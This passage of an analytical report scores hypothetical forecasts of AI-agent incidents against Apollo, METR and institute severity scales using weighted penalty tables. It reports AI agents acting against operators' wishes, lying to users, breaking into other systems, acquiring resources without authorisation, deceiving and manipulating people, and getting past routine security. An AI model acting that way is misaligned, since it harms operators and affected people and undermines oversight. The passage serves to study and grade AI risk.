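| Agents act against their operators' wishes in real use | Hundreds of documented cases | Correct |
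| They hide it | Many lies to users, but none of METR's 44 incidents defeated monitoring | Correct on a small scale |
| They break into other people's systems | Several cases, mostly during tests with some safeguards off | Correct |
| They pursue lasting goals of their own | Agents seem to have been trying to finish their tasks | Not shown |
| People can't regain control, or only at enormous cost | No known case | Hasn't happened |

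People argue most about the fourth row. The Institute for Security and Technology found that in all the summer cases the agents were focused on completing the task, or appearing to complete it, rather than on any broader aim. A critic can fairly say that this isn't the scheming the original warnings described. But as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out, agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage". A grader should therefore score the claim about goals separately from the claim about harm.

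The National Interest (2026) raises a different objection, that people chose to relax the safety limits, designed the test environment and gave the agents their tools, decisions it calls "reviewable and preventable". That may well be the right way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't establish how severe the incidents were. The same applies to the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet*, whose title is about what the Hugging Face attack might lead to.

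### Where the outcome falls on each scale

The known incidents count as deviations on Apollo's scale, since none comes close to a national-level event. On METR's overreach axis, the summer's agents got past routine security, but no one has reported an agent that withstood a serious effort to stop it.

The Institute for Security and Technology placed the summer cases at Level 2 on its own scale because they had reached real systems and shared one warning sign, unauthorised acquisition of resources. But it also found deception and manipulation in the British case, so that case alone showed three signs, which is one of the criteria for Level 4.

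The institute could reply that Level 4 requires all of its criteria together and that the British case did no known harm, but even this strict reading seems to lead to Level 3. The incidents followed a consistent pattern at two companies, and the Hugging Face case showed two signs together. OpenAI also said that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up, which is evidence of growing ability. The counts from X also support Level 3, since 698 incidents in five months are hard to call isolated.

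The best defence of Level 2 is that the summer's agents were being tested, so the incidents didn't happen in ordinary use. The institute doesn't use that defence, because it says the behaviour appeared in deployment. The same facts can therefore support Level 2, 3 or 4, depending on how a few words in the table are read.

### Scoring three forecasts

Here are three made-up forecasts of the worst incident publicly known by early December 2026. Apollo's scale needs an extra category for no incidents, and METR's tiers are reduced to three.

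| Forecast | Apollo | METR, overreach | Institute's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarmed** | Bounded loss of control | Resists an active shutdown effort | 5 |
| **Moderate** | Deviation | Gets past routine security | 3 |
| **Dismissive** | None | Stays within the task's bounds | 1 |

The next table gives their FIRM penalties with α = 0.75 and a weight of 1 for every threshold. The last two columns show how many times worse than a false alarm a miss must be for the alarmed forecast to beat the dismissive one, first with equal weights and then with weights that double at each threshold.

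| Outcome | Alarmed | Moderate | Dismissive | Equal weights | Doubling weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: deviation | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| METR: past routine security | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| Institute: Level 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 14 |
| Institute: Level 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Institute: Level 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1/3 | 1.1 |

The moderate forecast beats the dismissive one in every row, with or without doubling weights. The dismissive forecast comes out ahead only at Level 2, and only for someone who thinks a miss is less bad than a false alarm (or, with doubling weights, less than twice as bad). The moderate forecast also beats the alarmed one in every row except Level 4. Its zeros aren't impressive in themselves, since anyone can write an accurate moderate forecast after the event.

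The order of the other two is much less stable. With equal weights, the alarmed forecast wins or ties everywhere at α = 0.75, but with doubling weights it loses at Levels 2 and 3. On the institute's scale, changing only the level moves the break-even point from 3 to 1/3, so a dispute about the meaning of "and/or" can matter as much as a large disagreement about values. A more extreme warning does worse. If the alarmed forecaster had predicted strict loss of control on Apollo's scale, a miss would have to be more than twice as bad as a false alarm for that forecast to win with equal weights, and more than six times as bad with doubling weights.

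Tkeshelashvili and colleagues come close to declaring their own α when they write that even a 5% chance of the worst case should be enough to make governments treat the risk as a security priority. Acting at 5% corresponds to α = 0.95, which makes a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm. At that value, the alarmed forecast beats the dismissive one in every row, with either set of weights, but the alarmed forecast then means only that the chance is above 5%.

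These grades could still change as companies finish examining the incidents they haven't published. If one of those incidents had done damage on a national scale, the outcome would move up to bounded loss of control on Apollo's scale. At α = 0.75 with equal weights, the penalties would then be 0 for the alarmed forecast, 0.75 for the moderate one and 1.5 for the dismissive one.
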